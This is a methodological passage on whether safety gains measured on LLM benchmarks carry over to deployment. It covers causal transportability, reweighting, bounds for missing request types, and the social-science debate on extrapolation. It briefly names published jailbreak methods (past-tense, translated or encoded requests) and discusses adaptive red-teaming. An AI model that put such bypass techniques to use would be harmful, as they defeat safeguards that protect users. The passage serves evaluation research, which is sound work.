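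P*(w₁) × P(r₁|do(x), w₁) × P*(w₂|w₁, r₁) × P(r₂|do(x), w₂).

The two factors with do(x) belong to the model and are the same everywhere. The two with asterisks describe the target's users, including how they react to a reply. A benchmark of isolated prompts contains no information about those users.

Suppose each model either answers a direct request unsafely or refuses it, and half of the refused users try again with an indirect version. Suppose also that the unsafe rates on second attempts equal the benchmark's rates for indirect requests. The old model gives an unsafe answer in 20% + 80% × ½ × 40% = 36% of these conversations. The new model does so in 2% + 98% × ½ × 36% = 19.6%. The gain is 16.4 points, compared with 18 if nobody tries again. It is smaller because the new model refuses more often and so receives more second attempts, even though neither model has changed its behaviour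 on any input.

A change of scorer defeats the argument more simply, because it adds a direct arrow from S to Y that no description of the input can block. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 judge calls, concludes that replacing an LLM judge changes the measuring instrument. No single conversion of the new scores restores the old ones, because the ranking of some items changes. A developer who has kept the benchmark responses can remove the arrow by rescoring them with the target's scorer. This makes the two populations comparable, but the scorer may still be inaccurate. In the case Frauen and colleagues consider, where a judge favours long responses and no unbiased human labels are available, judging more examples makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

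### Combining several studies

Developers rarely rely on a single benchmark, and several studies together can sometimes determine an effect that none of them determines alone. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, criticizes the usual meta-analysis practice of taking a weighted average of all the studies, comparing it to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He proposes drawing a selection diagram to compare each study with the target, breaking the target effect into parts, and taking each part from a study that shares the relevant mechanism with the target.

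Pearl's example combines two randomized studies, neither of which is sufficient alone. The first has the right mechanism from the treatment to an intermediate variable, W (which here is not the whole input). The second has the right mechanism from the treatment and W to the outcome. The target effect is the sum, over the values of W, of P(y|w, do(x)) from the second study times P(w|do(x)) from the first.

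The refusal calculation can also combine results from two teams. One team might have expert judgements of how often each model's answers are unsafe, collected without the customer's instructions, while the other has refusal counts under those instructions but no expert judgements. With the earlier caveat about riskier requests, combining these results gives the gain in the target, whereas averaging the teams' headline figures would give a number with no clear meaning.

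A study of a population that differs from the target can still supply part of the estimate for the target. One of the studies in Pearl's diagrams differs from the target only in how common each value of Z is. Its average result is misleading, but its results within each value of Z apply equally well to the target. Similarly, a collection of adversarial prompts that is 95% indirect requests would be a poor guide to the average gain in most products, but it could provide the best available estimate of the gain on indirect requests if its indirect requests resemble the target's.

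Combining studies does not solve the earlier problem with tools and conversation length. If two features affect the label directly, the gain for a combination that no study tested cannot be determined without further assumptions.

### Where the diagram comes from

The theory's conclusions depend on which arrows the researcher leaves out of the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim assume that the researcher already has scientific knowledge of which mechanisms are the same in both populations. They admit that this is more demanding than the knowledge behind an ordinary causal graph. Data can sometimes refute a diagram, but as the tagger example showed, two diagrams with very different consequences can fit the same records.

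Language model developers can do part of this work more easily than most social scientists because they built part of the system. They know which text enters the context window, whether the model sees a topic label, and how the router chooses. They can also run experiments to look for moderators, for instance by rewriting direct requests as stories and running both models on the two versions. These tests reveal only the moderators that someone thinks to try. Much of the target is also outside developers' control, including the users, the websites an agent visits, and the instructions that business customers write. Without evidence to the contrary, a careful diagram would have arrows from S to all of these.

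The most direct check is to test a small sample from the target. Landesberg and Narayan set aside some expensive verdicts in each new setting to test whether their conversion still holds there, and if it fails they either relearn it or decline to report a level. A developer could test S-admissibility the same way, by drawing a few hundred of the target's inputs, sorting them by form, running both models and comparing the gains with the benchmark's 18 and 4 points. A clear mismatch would show that form is not enough, but a match would be weaker evidence because so small a sample can miss a rare moderator. Landesberg and Narayan also note that a test of the average can miss errors that cancel out between subgroups.

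Few AI researchers argue this way yet. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) considers a steering vector, an addition to a model's internal activations, that makes a model more honest on one set of prompts. Whether it would work on other prompts or in deployment is a question of transportability, but interpretability researchers have mostly not adopted the tools for answering it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends that regulators require an explicit statement of which tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions an evaluation covers, with evidence connecting the tests to that scope. A selection diagram would be one way to meet that requirement, since a reviewer could ask the developer to defend each missing arrow.

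## Reweighting a benchmark and the problem of missing cases

The transport formula multiplies the gain on each kind of request by that kind's share of the target and adds up the results. A developer can do this by hand with two kinds of request. But real prompts differ in language, length, topic and phrasing, and a benchmark may contain only one or two prompts with any given combination. The developer then has to estimate the quantities in the formula, and statisticians have three standard methods for this.

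### Weights, outcome models and doubly robust estimates

One method is to give each benchmark prompt an importance weight, which is its kind's share of the target divided by its kind's share of the benchmark. In the target with 10% direct and 90% indirect requests, a direct request has a weight of 0.10/0.80 = 0.125 and an indirect one has a weight of 0.90/0.20 = 4.5. The weighted average gain is 0.8 × 0.125 × 18 + 0.2 × 4.5 × 4 = 5.4 points, as before. Weighting requires no model of when a chatbot gives unsafe responses, but the weights must be correct.

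Researchers can't count how often each prompt occurs in free text, so they estimate the weights. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses this approach to predict a language model's score on a new programming benchmark from its results on an old one, without running any code for the new tasks. Neural networks estimate how probable a prompt is in each benchmark, and the method weights the old results accordingly. It assumes that, for a fixed model and scoring method, the expected score depends only on the distribution of prompts.

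A developer can instead use the benchmark results to fit an outcome model, which predicts each language model's unsafe rate from the features of a prompt. The developer then applies the outcome model to a sample of prompts from the target and averages the predicted gains. This doesn't require scoring any responses from the target. But the predictions have to be accurate for the prompts that are common in the target, and the benchmark may contain few of those.

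The doubly robust method combines the two. It starts from the outcome model's average prediction for the target and corrects it with the weighted prediction errors on the benchmark. If m(x) is the predicted gain on prompt x, g(x) the measured gain and w(x) the estimated weight, the estimate is

average of m(x) over the target + average of w(x) × (g(x) − m(x)) over the benchmark.

Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026) show in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* that the error of such an estimate is the product of the error in the weights and the error in the outcome model, averaged over the source. The estimate therefore has no error if either the weights or the outcome model has none.

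Suppose the developer estimates the weights as 0.5 and 3 when they should be 0.125 and 4.5. Suppose also that the outcome model predicts a gain of 10 points on indirect requests, but the true gain is 4. The true gain in the target is still 5.4 points.

| Weights | Outcome model | Weighting alone | Outcome model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 5.4 points | 10.8 points | 5.4 points |
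| Wrong | Right | 9.6 points | 5.4 points | 5.4 points |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9.6 points | 10.8 points | 7.2 points |

When the weights and the predicted gains are both wrong, the doubly robust estimate is off by 1.8 points. Indirect requests make up a fifth of the benchmark. Their weight is too low by 1.5 and their predicted gain is too high by 6 points, so the error is 0.2 × 1.5 × 6 = 1.8 points.

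Shi and colleagues designed an estimator for a harder case, in which a small sample has expert labels, a larger sample has only cheap labels, and the target has no labels. Each labelled sample may differ from the target in its own way, so each needs its own weights. They tested the method on Chatbot Arena data from different periods, withholding the target's labels during estimation.

"Doubly robust" means that the developer has two chances to model the recorded features correctly. It doesn't mean that the method corrects for features nobody recorded. When the target's indirect requests were all multi-step tasks and nobody had recorded that, the true gain was 2.7 points, but all three methods would give 5.4 with form as the only recorded feature.

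### The cost of unequal weights

After reweighting, one indirect prompt counts as much as 36 direct ones, so the estimate depends mostly on the 200 indirect prompts in a benchmark of 1,000. Statisticians summarize the loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted prompts that would give the same precision:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.125² + 200 × 4.5²) ≈ 246.

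The benchmark gain of 15.2 points has a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 18 points. By the same unpaired calculation, the reweighted gain of 5.4 points has an interval of roughly −3 to 14. Even if every assumption behind the weights is true, the developer has clear evidence of an improvement only on the benchmark's mixture, not on the target's.

Adding prompts helps only if they are of a kind the benchmark has too little of. Another 700 direct prompts would leave the effective sample size at about 246, while another 700 indirect ones would raise it to about 1,096. A developer who knows roughly what the target looks like should therefore choose the mix of prompts before paying for any scoring.

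A few large weights make the estimate much noisier because the formula squares each weight, so doubling a prompt's weight quadruples its contribution to the variance. Squared weights also appear in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026), which derives estimates for scores weighted to match deployment. To estimate the gap between two models, the paper uses the difference on each prompt and reduces the noise with cheap signals, such as an automated judge's comparison of the two responses.

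Reweighting can make an estimate much less precise. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, reanalyzes a field experiment on a programme that gave cash grants to groups of young adults in Northern Uganda. Among the participants, the grants raised vocational training by 337 hours, with a standard error of 16. After weighting the participants to resemble the rest of the region in age, gender, education and assets, Huang estimates an increase of 207 hours, with a standard error of 68. The weighted effect on earnings was barely larger than its standard error.

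If the benchmark had contained one indirect prompt in 1,000, that prompt would have had a weight of 900, and the effective sample size would have been about one. With no indirect prompts, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

### Requests that the benchmark lacks

Overlap is the condition that every kind of case in the target also occurs in the source. Huang shows that when overlap fails, the error equals the share of the target that the source lacks, multiplied by the difference between the average effect on the covered cases and the average effect on the missing ones.

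In Uganda, the government invited grant proposals, screened them and funded a random selection of those that passed. The rest of the region includes people who would never have applied. Even if researchers measured everyone's motivation perfectly, they would have no results for unmotivated people, because none were in the experiment. Huang concludes that neither later adjustment nor more data on people's characteristics can repair a failure of overlap, where the experiment includes nobody from part of the wider population. Likewise, if a benchmark's prompts all came without tools, reweighting them can't show whether a safety improvement carries over to prompts with tools.

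Suppose the target has 5% direct requests, 45% indirect requests and 50% requests of a kind absent from the benchmark, such as tasks with web access. The covered half contributes 0.05 × 18 + 0.45 × 4 = 2.7 points to the overall gain. Deployment logs put the old model's unsafe rate on the missing kind at 30%, but nobody has run the new model on it. If the new model never responded unsafely to these requests, the gain on them would be 30 points. If it always did, there would be a loss of 70. The overall gain therefore lies somewhere between

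2.7 − 0.5 × 70 = −32.3 points and 2.7 + 0.5 × 30 = 17.7 points.

This is a worst-case bound. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the idea to the statistician William Cochran, who considered it for surveys with missing answers in 1953 but gave it up because the results were often so conservative. The economist Charles Manski applied it to causal effects in 1990. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) shows that, for a single unknown probability, the bound is as wide as the share of outcomes that are missing. Here half the target is missing and only the new model's rate is unknown, so the bound is 50 percentage points wide. Adding more benchmark prompts of the old kinds would not narrow it.

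The bound runs from −32.3 to 17.7, so the new model could be safer or less safe than the old one. Any narrower range depends on further assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the bound.

| What the developer knows or assumes about the missing kind | Gain on the missing kind | Gain in the target |
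|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even the old model's rate | −100 to 100 points | −47.3 to 52.7 points |
| The old model's unsafe rate is 30% | −70 to 30 points | −32.3 to 17.7 points |
| Also, the gain is within 10 points of the gain on indirect requests | −6 to 14 points | −0.3 to 9.7 points |
| Also, the new model is no worse than the old one | 0 to 14 points | 2.7 to 9.7 points |
| The average gain is the same as on the covered half | 5.4 points | 5.4 points |

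The third row uses what *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls a bounded-variation assumption, which limits how far the unobserved average can be from the observed one. The 10-point limit needs a justification specific to each case. The assumption that the new model is no worse is also doubtful when the missing kind of request involves tools that developers did not use in safety training. The last row is the most precise and the hardest to defend, but a developer implicitly assumes it when reweighting the covered requests and calling the result the gain in deployment.

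The same arithmetic can also show what would reverse the conclusion. The overall gain is positive as long as the loss on the missing kind is below 5.4 points, which puts the new model's unsafe rate there below 35.4%. A colleague who knows the product may find it easier to judge whether the rate is below that threshold than to guess the rate itself.

Huang proposes a similar summary for experiments, the overlap robustness value. It is how large two shares, assumed equal, would have to be to bring the estimated effect to zero. The first is the share of the target missing from the experiment, and the second is the share of the variation in effects explained by whether a case is covered or missing. For the Ugandan grants, the value is 37% for training and 18% for earnings, so the earnings result is more fragile. Huang warns against relying on this number alone, because a large missing group with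 a slightly different effect, or a small one with a very different effect, could also overturn a result.

Huang also explains why experiments on uniform groups of people can look more robust than experiments on varied ones. The effect hardly differs between subgroups, but that may only be because the researchers left out the people who respond differently. Similarly, a benchmark made up entirely of direct requests would look very stable, with a gain near 18 points in every subgroup.

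The developer could instead drop the missing kind from the claim and report a gain of 5.4 points for the half of the target that the benchmark covers. This result is legitimate as long as the developer says that it applies only to that half.

The best remedy is usually to collect the missing cases. If the new model responded unsafely to 40 of 200 randomly chosen requests of the missing kind, a 95% interval for its unsafe rate on such requests would be about 14% to 26%. If we treat the other figures as exact, the overall gain would then be between 5 and 10 points.

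### Moderators that nobody recorded

A benchmark may cover every kind of request and still mislead if a moderator is missing from the records. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, 2026) point out that a moderator can be omitted even when the relevant information is in the text. Methods for adjusting text data first turn each text into a list of numbers, and that step discards information. A person might notice a difference between two prompts that is missing from the numbers.

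Lin and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The source was MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, and the targets were two altered versions of it. One version changed surface details, such as the numbers in a problem, but kept the reasoning the same. The other changed the reasoning needed to solve the problem. The researchers expected that GPT-4.1 had seen the original problems in training but not the altered ones. They used a doubly robust method to estimate its performance on each altered version, then compared the estimate with its actual performance. To represent the problems for the adjustment, they tried word lists, several older language models and GPT-4.1 itself.

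The adjusted estimates were too optimistic for both altered versions, and more so when the reasoning had changed. The weights help explain why. If the source and target sets look identical, every weight is 1, and so is the average squared weight. With most of the representations, that average stayed close to 1 even for the problems with changed reasoning. These representations had lost the difference between the two sets, so the adjustment corrected almost nothing. GPT-4.1's own representation gave a much larger average and appeared to lose the least information.

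This evidence is about capability, specifically one model's success at mathematics. The study does not cover refusals or unsafe responses, or compare an old model with a new one. The same mechanism could affect a safety benchmark, but the study does not measure how often or how strongly it does.

Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on the error. The recorded features may miss differences in the outcome and in how common cases are in the target. The error is at most the product of the root-mean-square sizes of these two omissions (the square root of the average square of each), multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the omissions coincide.

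The same algebra applies to a safety gain. In the example with role-plays and multi-step tasks, the developer has recorded only form, so it assigns every indirect request a gain of 4 points and a weight of 4.5. The true gains are 7 points for role-plays and 1 for multi-step tasks, and the true weights are 0 and 9, because the target contains no role-plays. On a fifth of the benchmark, the gain is therefore off by 3 points and the weight by 4.5. Averaged over the whole benchmark, the typical sizes of these errors are 1.34 points and 2.01, and their product is 2.7 points, exactly the difference between the estimate of 5.4 and the true gain of 2.7. The error reaches its limit because the omissions coincide perfectly, since the requests that become more common are the ones with the smaller gain. If role-plays and multi-step tasks had become more common in equal proportion, recording only form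 would have caused no error.

The developer does not know the true gains and weights, so they have to assume how strong the omitted features are. Lin and colleagues suggest calibrating this assumption by hiding a recorded feature and measuring how much worse the adjustment performs. For example, a developer could hide each prompt's language and ask whether an unrecorded feature could plausibly matter more than language does. If some target results are available, the developer can also increase the assumed strength until the limit reaches the true performance. When Lin and colleagues used the limit to train models, increasing the assumed strength improved performance on the target at first, but very high values made it worse. The best setting was more than ten times higher for a dataset of emotion ratings than for one of hate speech, so a single default is unlikely to work everywhere. The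 method also assumes overlap, so it gives no protection against requests that the benchmark lacks entirely.

Jin and colleagues compared psychological experiments across sites and found that adjusting for recorded characteristics did not reliably bring one site's estimate closer to another site's result. Because the adjusted prediction intervals understated the remaining uncertainty, they sometimes missed the other site's result more often than intervals that ignored the differences between sites. Jin and colleagues also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in who took part explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

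Jin and colleagues built intervals by assuming that the unexplained shift, on a standardized scale, was no larger than the recorded shift. For most hypotheses, these intervals contained the other site's result about 95% of the time, and they were much narrower than worst-case intervals. The assumption also held in a third dataset, for which researchers had deliberately chosen different kinds of participants, although the intervals there were wider than necessary.

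Their explanation is that sites differ because of many small accidents, which affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics about equally. Deliberate matching breaks this connection. If researchers give every site the same mix of ages and incomes, the recorded difference is zero and gives no information about unrecorded differences. The same is true when a developer selects benchmark prompts to match the target's languages and topics. The match is useful, but its closeness is not evidence that the unrecorded features also match.

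### How far benchmarks are from ordinary chats

Public safety benchmarks differ from what most people type into chatbots. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It measured similarity using word frequencies and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by word frequencies and 0.19 by embeddings, but between benchmark prompts and real queries it was about 0.06 by either measure. By other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

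These figures show that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic. As Kaur notes, the figures do not show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks, which their designers meant to imitate. Measuring that difference would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

The distances also do not show that a safety gain fails to carry over. If the alternative fix in the running example lowered the unsafe rate by 12 points on every prompt, its gain would be the same in any target, however distant. Distance in an embedding reflects topic and wording, which may or may not be the moderators that determine the gain. The old model's unsafe rate, rather than distance, limits the gain in ordinary traffic. If the old model responded unsafely to 0.1% of ordinary queries, no successor could gain more than 0.1 points on them.

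To infer the gain from the distance, a developer needs an assumption that connects the two. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) narrows worst-case bounds by assuming smoothness, which means that similar cases have similar average outcomes. If the gain could change by no more than a known amount per unit of distance, the measured distance would limit the difference between the benchmark gain and the target gain. This assumption is a poor fit for safety behaviour. Kaur cites published attacks that succeed by putting a request in the past tense, translating it or encoding it. A past-tense version shares nearly all its words with the original, yet the model may refuse one and answer the other. Distance alone, whether short or long, therefore can't establish whether the gain carries over.

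### Harms too rare to appear

Some unsafe responses are so rare that a benchmark may contain none, even if its prompts are a perfect sample of the target. Kaur calculates how much a clean result, with no unsafe responses, should change someone's mind. Suppose a benchmark has 520 independent prompts, the size of AdvBench, and the true unsafe rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. The probability of a clean result is 0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 59% at the higher rate and 0.9995⁵²⁰ ≈ 77% at the lower one. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely would still put the probability of the higher one at 44%.

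The problem is worse when measuring a safety gain. If the old model's failure rate is 0.1%, the new model's is 0.05% and their failures are independent, there is about a 46% chance that neither model fails on such a benchmark. The measured gain is then zero, even though the new model has halved the failure rate. Reweighting cannot help, because any weighted average of zeros is zero.

Two candidate rates are much easier to tell apart when the harm is common. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.07 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. A ratio of 0.1 requires 458 prompts at these rates, 4,602 at rates ten times lower and 46,049 at rates a hundred times lower. Whatever the true rate is, zero unsafe responses in 520 prompts also support an upper limit of 0.57% with 95% confidence. These figures assume independent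 prompts.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than establishing that one of them has a low rate. Kaur estimates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and that 520 would give only a 23% chance. Pairing the prompts, so that both models answer the same ones, would usually reduce the number needed.

To reduce the number of prompts needed, Kaur proposes actively searching for failures. Suppose testers who adapt their attacks as they go would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at the 0.1% rate. These success rates are illustrative, and real testers would have to measure theirs on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. A campaign that succeeds against nearly every model reveals little about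 any of them. The result also shows whether skilled attackers can obtain a harmful response, not how often users receive one, so a developer cannot use it as an unsafe rate in the transport formula.

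## The social-science dispute over how extrapolation is justified

Reweighting assumes that the gain on each kind of request is the same in the target, and benchmark results alone can't justify that assumption. Social scientists face the same problem when a government wants to copy a programme that worked somewhere else. They mostly agree that an experiment alone does not justify extending its result to other people and places, but they disagree about what does, and about how much of that justification a formal theory can provide.

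### Arguing from similarity

The oldest approach comes from Donald Campbell and his co-authors. In *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, Khosrowi (2021) credits them with describing the threats to generalization in detail and giving good advice on designing studies that avoid them. But Khosrowi objects that they treat external validity largely as a property of a study's design or its estimate, and offer little guidance on how to reason about a new population when important differences remain.

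Written out in full, an argument from similarity runs as follows:

1. The study found an effect.
2. The target resembles the study's population and setting, and none of the known threats applies.
3. The respects in which they resemble each other include everything on which the effect depends.
4. So the effect in the target is about the same.

The third premise is the hardest to establish, because a list of threats helps a researcher look for relevant differences but cannot show that it covers all of them.

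Some researchers avoid the third premise by extrapolating unless they have a specific reason to expect a difference. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this simple induction in his book *Across the Boundaries*. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this rule permits extrapolation most freely where knowledge is poorest, because the less anyone knows about two populations, the fewer differences they can name. Under this rule, a developer who has never looked at a customer's traffic could assume the same safety gain there, having no specific reason to expect a different one.

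### Support factors

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright object to treating external validity as a yes-or-no question. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), they argue that a trial can be useful even if its result holds nowhere else. It might refute a general theory, or show that a treatment can work at all. Conversely, a result that researchers have repeated many times may fail the next time.

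Deaton and Cartwright use Bertrand Russell's chicken as an example of a failure after many successes. The farmer feeds her every morning, so she comes to expect food when he appears, until on Christmas morning he wrings her neck. They add that a randomized trial would have led her to the same expectation. Her error came from not understanding the social and economic arrangement that made the farmer feed her, rather than from her method. A developer whose new model has beaten the old one on six benchmarks, all made up of single requests in English, is in a similar position, because the gain may depend on something the six have in common.

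Deaton and Cartwright also argue that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, so a rigorous experiment combined with a loose claim of similarity supports very little. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that the benchmark gain is real and 60% sure that the target resembles the benchmark in every relevant respect. An argument that needs both premises cannot make its conclusion more than 60% probable. Testing ten times as many benchmark prompts might raise the 99% to 99.9%, but the limit would remain 60%. Deaton and Cartwright think researchers put far too much of their effort into establishing the first kind of premise.

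To explain why effects differ between places, they use the idea of a support factor, a condition that must be present for a cause to produce its effect. A television left on can burn a house down, but only with something like faulty wiring and tinder nearby. Their equation for the outcome of unit i is

Y_i = θ(w_i) T_i + Σ_j γ_j x_ij.

T_i is 1 if the unit receives the treatment and 0 if it does not. The x terms are other causes of the outcome, and each γ is the strength of one of them. The list w_i contains the unit's support factors, and the function θ maps them to the treatment's effect on that unit. For a benchmark, T_i = 1 means the new model answers prompt i, and θ(w_i) is the negative of the safety gain on that prompt.

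Two populations have the same average effect if and only if the average of θ(w_i) is the same in both, so their mixtures of cases can differ. In the running example, the gain was 18 points on direct requests, 7 on role-plays and 1 on multi-step tasks, for a benchmark average of 15.2. A target with 75% direct requests, 25% role-plays and no multi-step tasks would average 15.25. This near-match would be a coincidence, and it would disappear once users began to send multi-step tasks.

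Deaton and Cartwright want researchers to find out why a treatment works. Many countries pay poor families on condition that their children attend school or visit a clinic, and these payments have succeeded in many trials. Deaton and Cartwright attribute this success to conditions that hold in many countries: people want the money and don't object too strongly to schooling or vaccination, there are schools and clinics nearby with enough staff, and the agency in charge cares about the families. Researchers can use the same conditions to identify places where the payments will fail, such as districts without clinics.

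A developer could write a similar list for safety training. It might include the conditions that the model can recognize the harmful aim from the text, that a business customer's instructions do not override the training, and that the old model would have answered unsafely. The developer could then compare each condition with what is known about a particular product. The list may still be wrong for a new setting, because support factors can differ between settings. Deaton and Cartwright give the example of pressing a lever, which makes toast in a toaster but not in a car.

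### The same contract under two employers

A trial in Kenya shows how much a result can depend on a support factor that earlier experiments held constant. Contract teachers work on fixed terms outside the civil service, so a school can decline to renew a poor teacher's contract. In an earlier programme run by a non-governmental organization (NGO) in Western Kenya, pupils taught by contract teachers scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than pupils taught by civil servants. In *Scaling Up What Works*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2013) tested whether the benefit would hold in the rest of the country and under government management.

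An experiment in Kenya sampled 192 government primary schools from all eight provinces and randomly divided them into three groups of 64. One group received no contract teacher. The charity World Vision Kenya ran the contract-teacher programme in the second group, and the Ministry of Education ran it in the third, with identical contracts. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations under World Vision. The effect under the ministry was significantly smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

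The programme's effect depended on who ran it and little on where it took place. Bold and colleagues compared localities and schools with different starting conditions and found no reason to distrust the earlier studies because of their location. A researcher who reweighted the NGO results for pupils and regions would therefore have wrongly predicted a clear benefit in the ministry's schools. Researchers cannot estimate how the effect depends on who runs the programme from an experiment run entirely by one NGO.

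Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) conclude in the published version of the study, *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, that differences in the teachers' recorded characteristics explain little of the gap. They point instead to politics and administration. During the trial, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Teachers in the ministry's group received their salaries later and were more likely to feel that the union represented them. Test scores improved less where teachers felt represented. A renewable contract motivates a teacher who believes that renewal depends on performance, so that belief is a plausible support factor. Bold and colleagues describe their evidence on politics and administration as more tentative than the difference in test scores.

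The estimate of zero effect under the ministry also needs some qualification. Before the programme began, pupils in the ministry's schools scored 0.14 standard deviations above the control group. That difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate depends on whether the analysis adjusts for it, and the preferred analysis does. The ministry's schools also had a contract teacher for fewer months, 11.6 out of 17 compared with 13.0 under the other employer. Some versions of the contract produced gains under the ministry. Across both employers, the largest improvement, 0.4 standard deviations, came with higher pay and a trained parents' committee, although some of these comparisons involve very few schools.

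A company that licenses a language model to other businesses may be in the same position as the researchers before this trial. Each business gets the same model but writes its own instructions and does its own monitoring, so a safety gain measured under the developer's careful management is like the NGO result.

### Pearl's exchange with Deaton and Cartwright

Deaton and Cartwright accept that reweighting can help if the recorded features are exactly the support factors, the source and target overlap, and the same causal equation governs both.

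They describe Pearl and Bareinboim's theory as more general than reweighting, but object that it depends on causal assumptions of its own. Randomized trials are attractive because they yield an estimate without a complete and correct account of the causal structure. According to the objection, researchers need that account once they try to use the result somewhere else, so the trial loses this advantage.

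Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, welcomes their attack on the special status of trials but rejects this objection. Randomization deals with the reasons some people take a treatment and others do not, which researchers may know nothing about. Transport formulas deal with differences between populations, such as those created by how a trial recruits its participants. Researchers partly control recruitment, so they can often defend their assumptions about it. Pearl considers it progress to replace obscure assumptions with ones that people can scrutinize.

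Pearl also relies on the proof that the transportability algorithm is complete. He argues that if the theory requires an assumption, it is pointless to complain that the assumption is too strong, because a researcher can drop it only by assuming something else. He even calls the problem of generalizing "solved" because the algorithm is complete.

In their rejoinder, *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, Deaton and Cartwright (2018) recommend Pearl and Bareinboim's work "albeit with caveats". They argue that a researcher must know both how two populations differ and that everything else relevant is similar. Each missing arrow from S represents an assumption of such similarity. The completeness result shows which facts must hold, but Deaton and Cartwright ask what justifies believing those facts, and they expect the answer to come from theory, observation and experiments of many kinds.

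The education researcher Stephen Raudenbush had defended a looser alternative, the common practice of describing a sample in enough detail for informed readers to judge whether the result extends to similar groups. Deaton and Cartwright are equally unimpressed by this practice. They ask in what ways the groups must be similar, since a casual description of the participants is unlikely to pick out populations with the same causal structure.

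The Kenyan trial helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose researchers had drawn a selection diagram before the ministry's programme began. If they had left out the arrow from S to the way teachers respond to a contract, they could have derived a benefit in the ministry's schools. If they had included it, they would have concluded that the NGO results could not settle the question. Both derivations would have been correct. To choose between the diagrams, the researchers would have needed to know about the union and the ministry's payroll, which they could not have learned from a theorem. Khosrowi likewise argues that existing strategies show which inferences are valid but offer little guidance on how to establish that their premises are true.

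Some of this dispute does not apply to safety gains. A developer who runs both models on every prompt doesn't need randomization to make the comparison fair, and one who samples the prompts controls recruitment just as Pearl describes. Deaton and Cartwright's question about similarity still applies, so the developer has to explain why a business customer's instructions, or a new set of tools, would leave the gain on a given kind of request unchanged.

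### The extrapolator's circle

Justifying an extrapolation by studying the target raises a problem that Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks had pointed it out in the 1990s about experiments on animals. Extrapolation is worthwhile only when researchers cannot easily study the target directly. To justify it, they must learn that the target is similar in the ways that matter. But if they learn enough to be sure of that, they may already know the effect in the target, which would make the original experiment unnecessary.

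Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, shows how easily reweighting runs into the extrapolator's circle. Two populations may differ in how common a feature is, in how strongly that feature changes the effect, or in whether the causal path exists at all. Reweighting corrects only for the first difference. Extra tutoring might help pupils benefit from ordinary lessons in one district but expose them to ridicule and undermine their confidence in another. Counting the tutored pupils in the second district would not reveal this.

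The running example fits a simple equation of the kind that Khosrowi uses:

gain = 18 − 14W,

where W is 1 for an indirect request and 0 for a direct one. With 90% indirect requests, this gives the earlier figure of 5.4 points. But suppose that, in the target, the coefficient is 20 instead of 14, perhaps because users there disguise their requests more skilfully. The true gain is then 18 − 20 × 0.9 = 0, and reweighting still gives 5.4. To discover the new coefficient, the developer would have to run both models on direct and indirect requests from the target. Those results, combined with the share of each kind, would give the target's gain without any help from the benchmark.

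Steel's solution is to compare only part of the mechanism, a method called comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the chain of steps from cause to effect in the population they can study. They then compare it with the target population at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. A late step through which the whole effect must pass is especially informative, because an important difference earlier in the chain should show up there.

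Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats, but experiments had not found the same effect in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. A trial on people would have been unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second stage, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Laboratory work on human cells also found the kind of mutation seen in rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without observing the whole process in a living person.

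Khosrowi reports that another philosopher, Julian Reiss, doubts whether even this case escaped the circle. The method also aims only to establish that a cause matters in the target. It does not give the size of the effect, which a developer may need to choose between two safety fixes.

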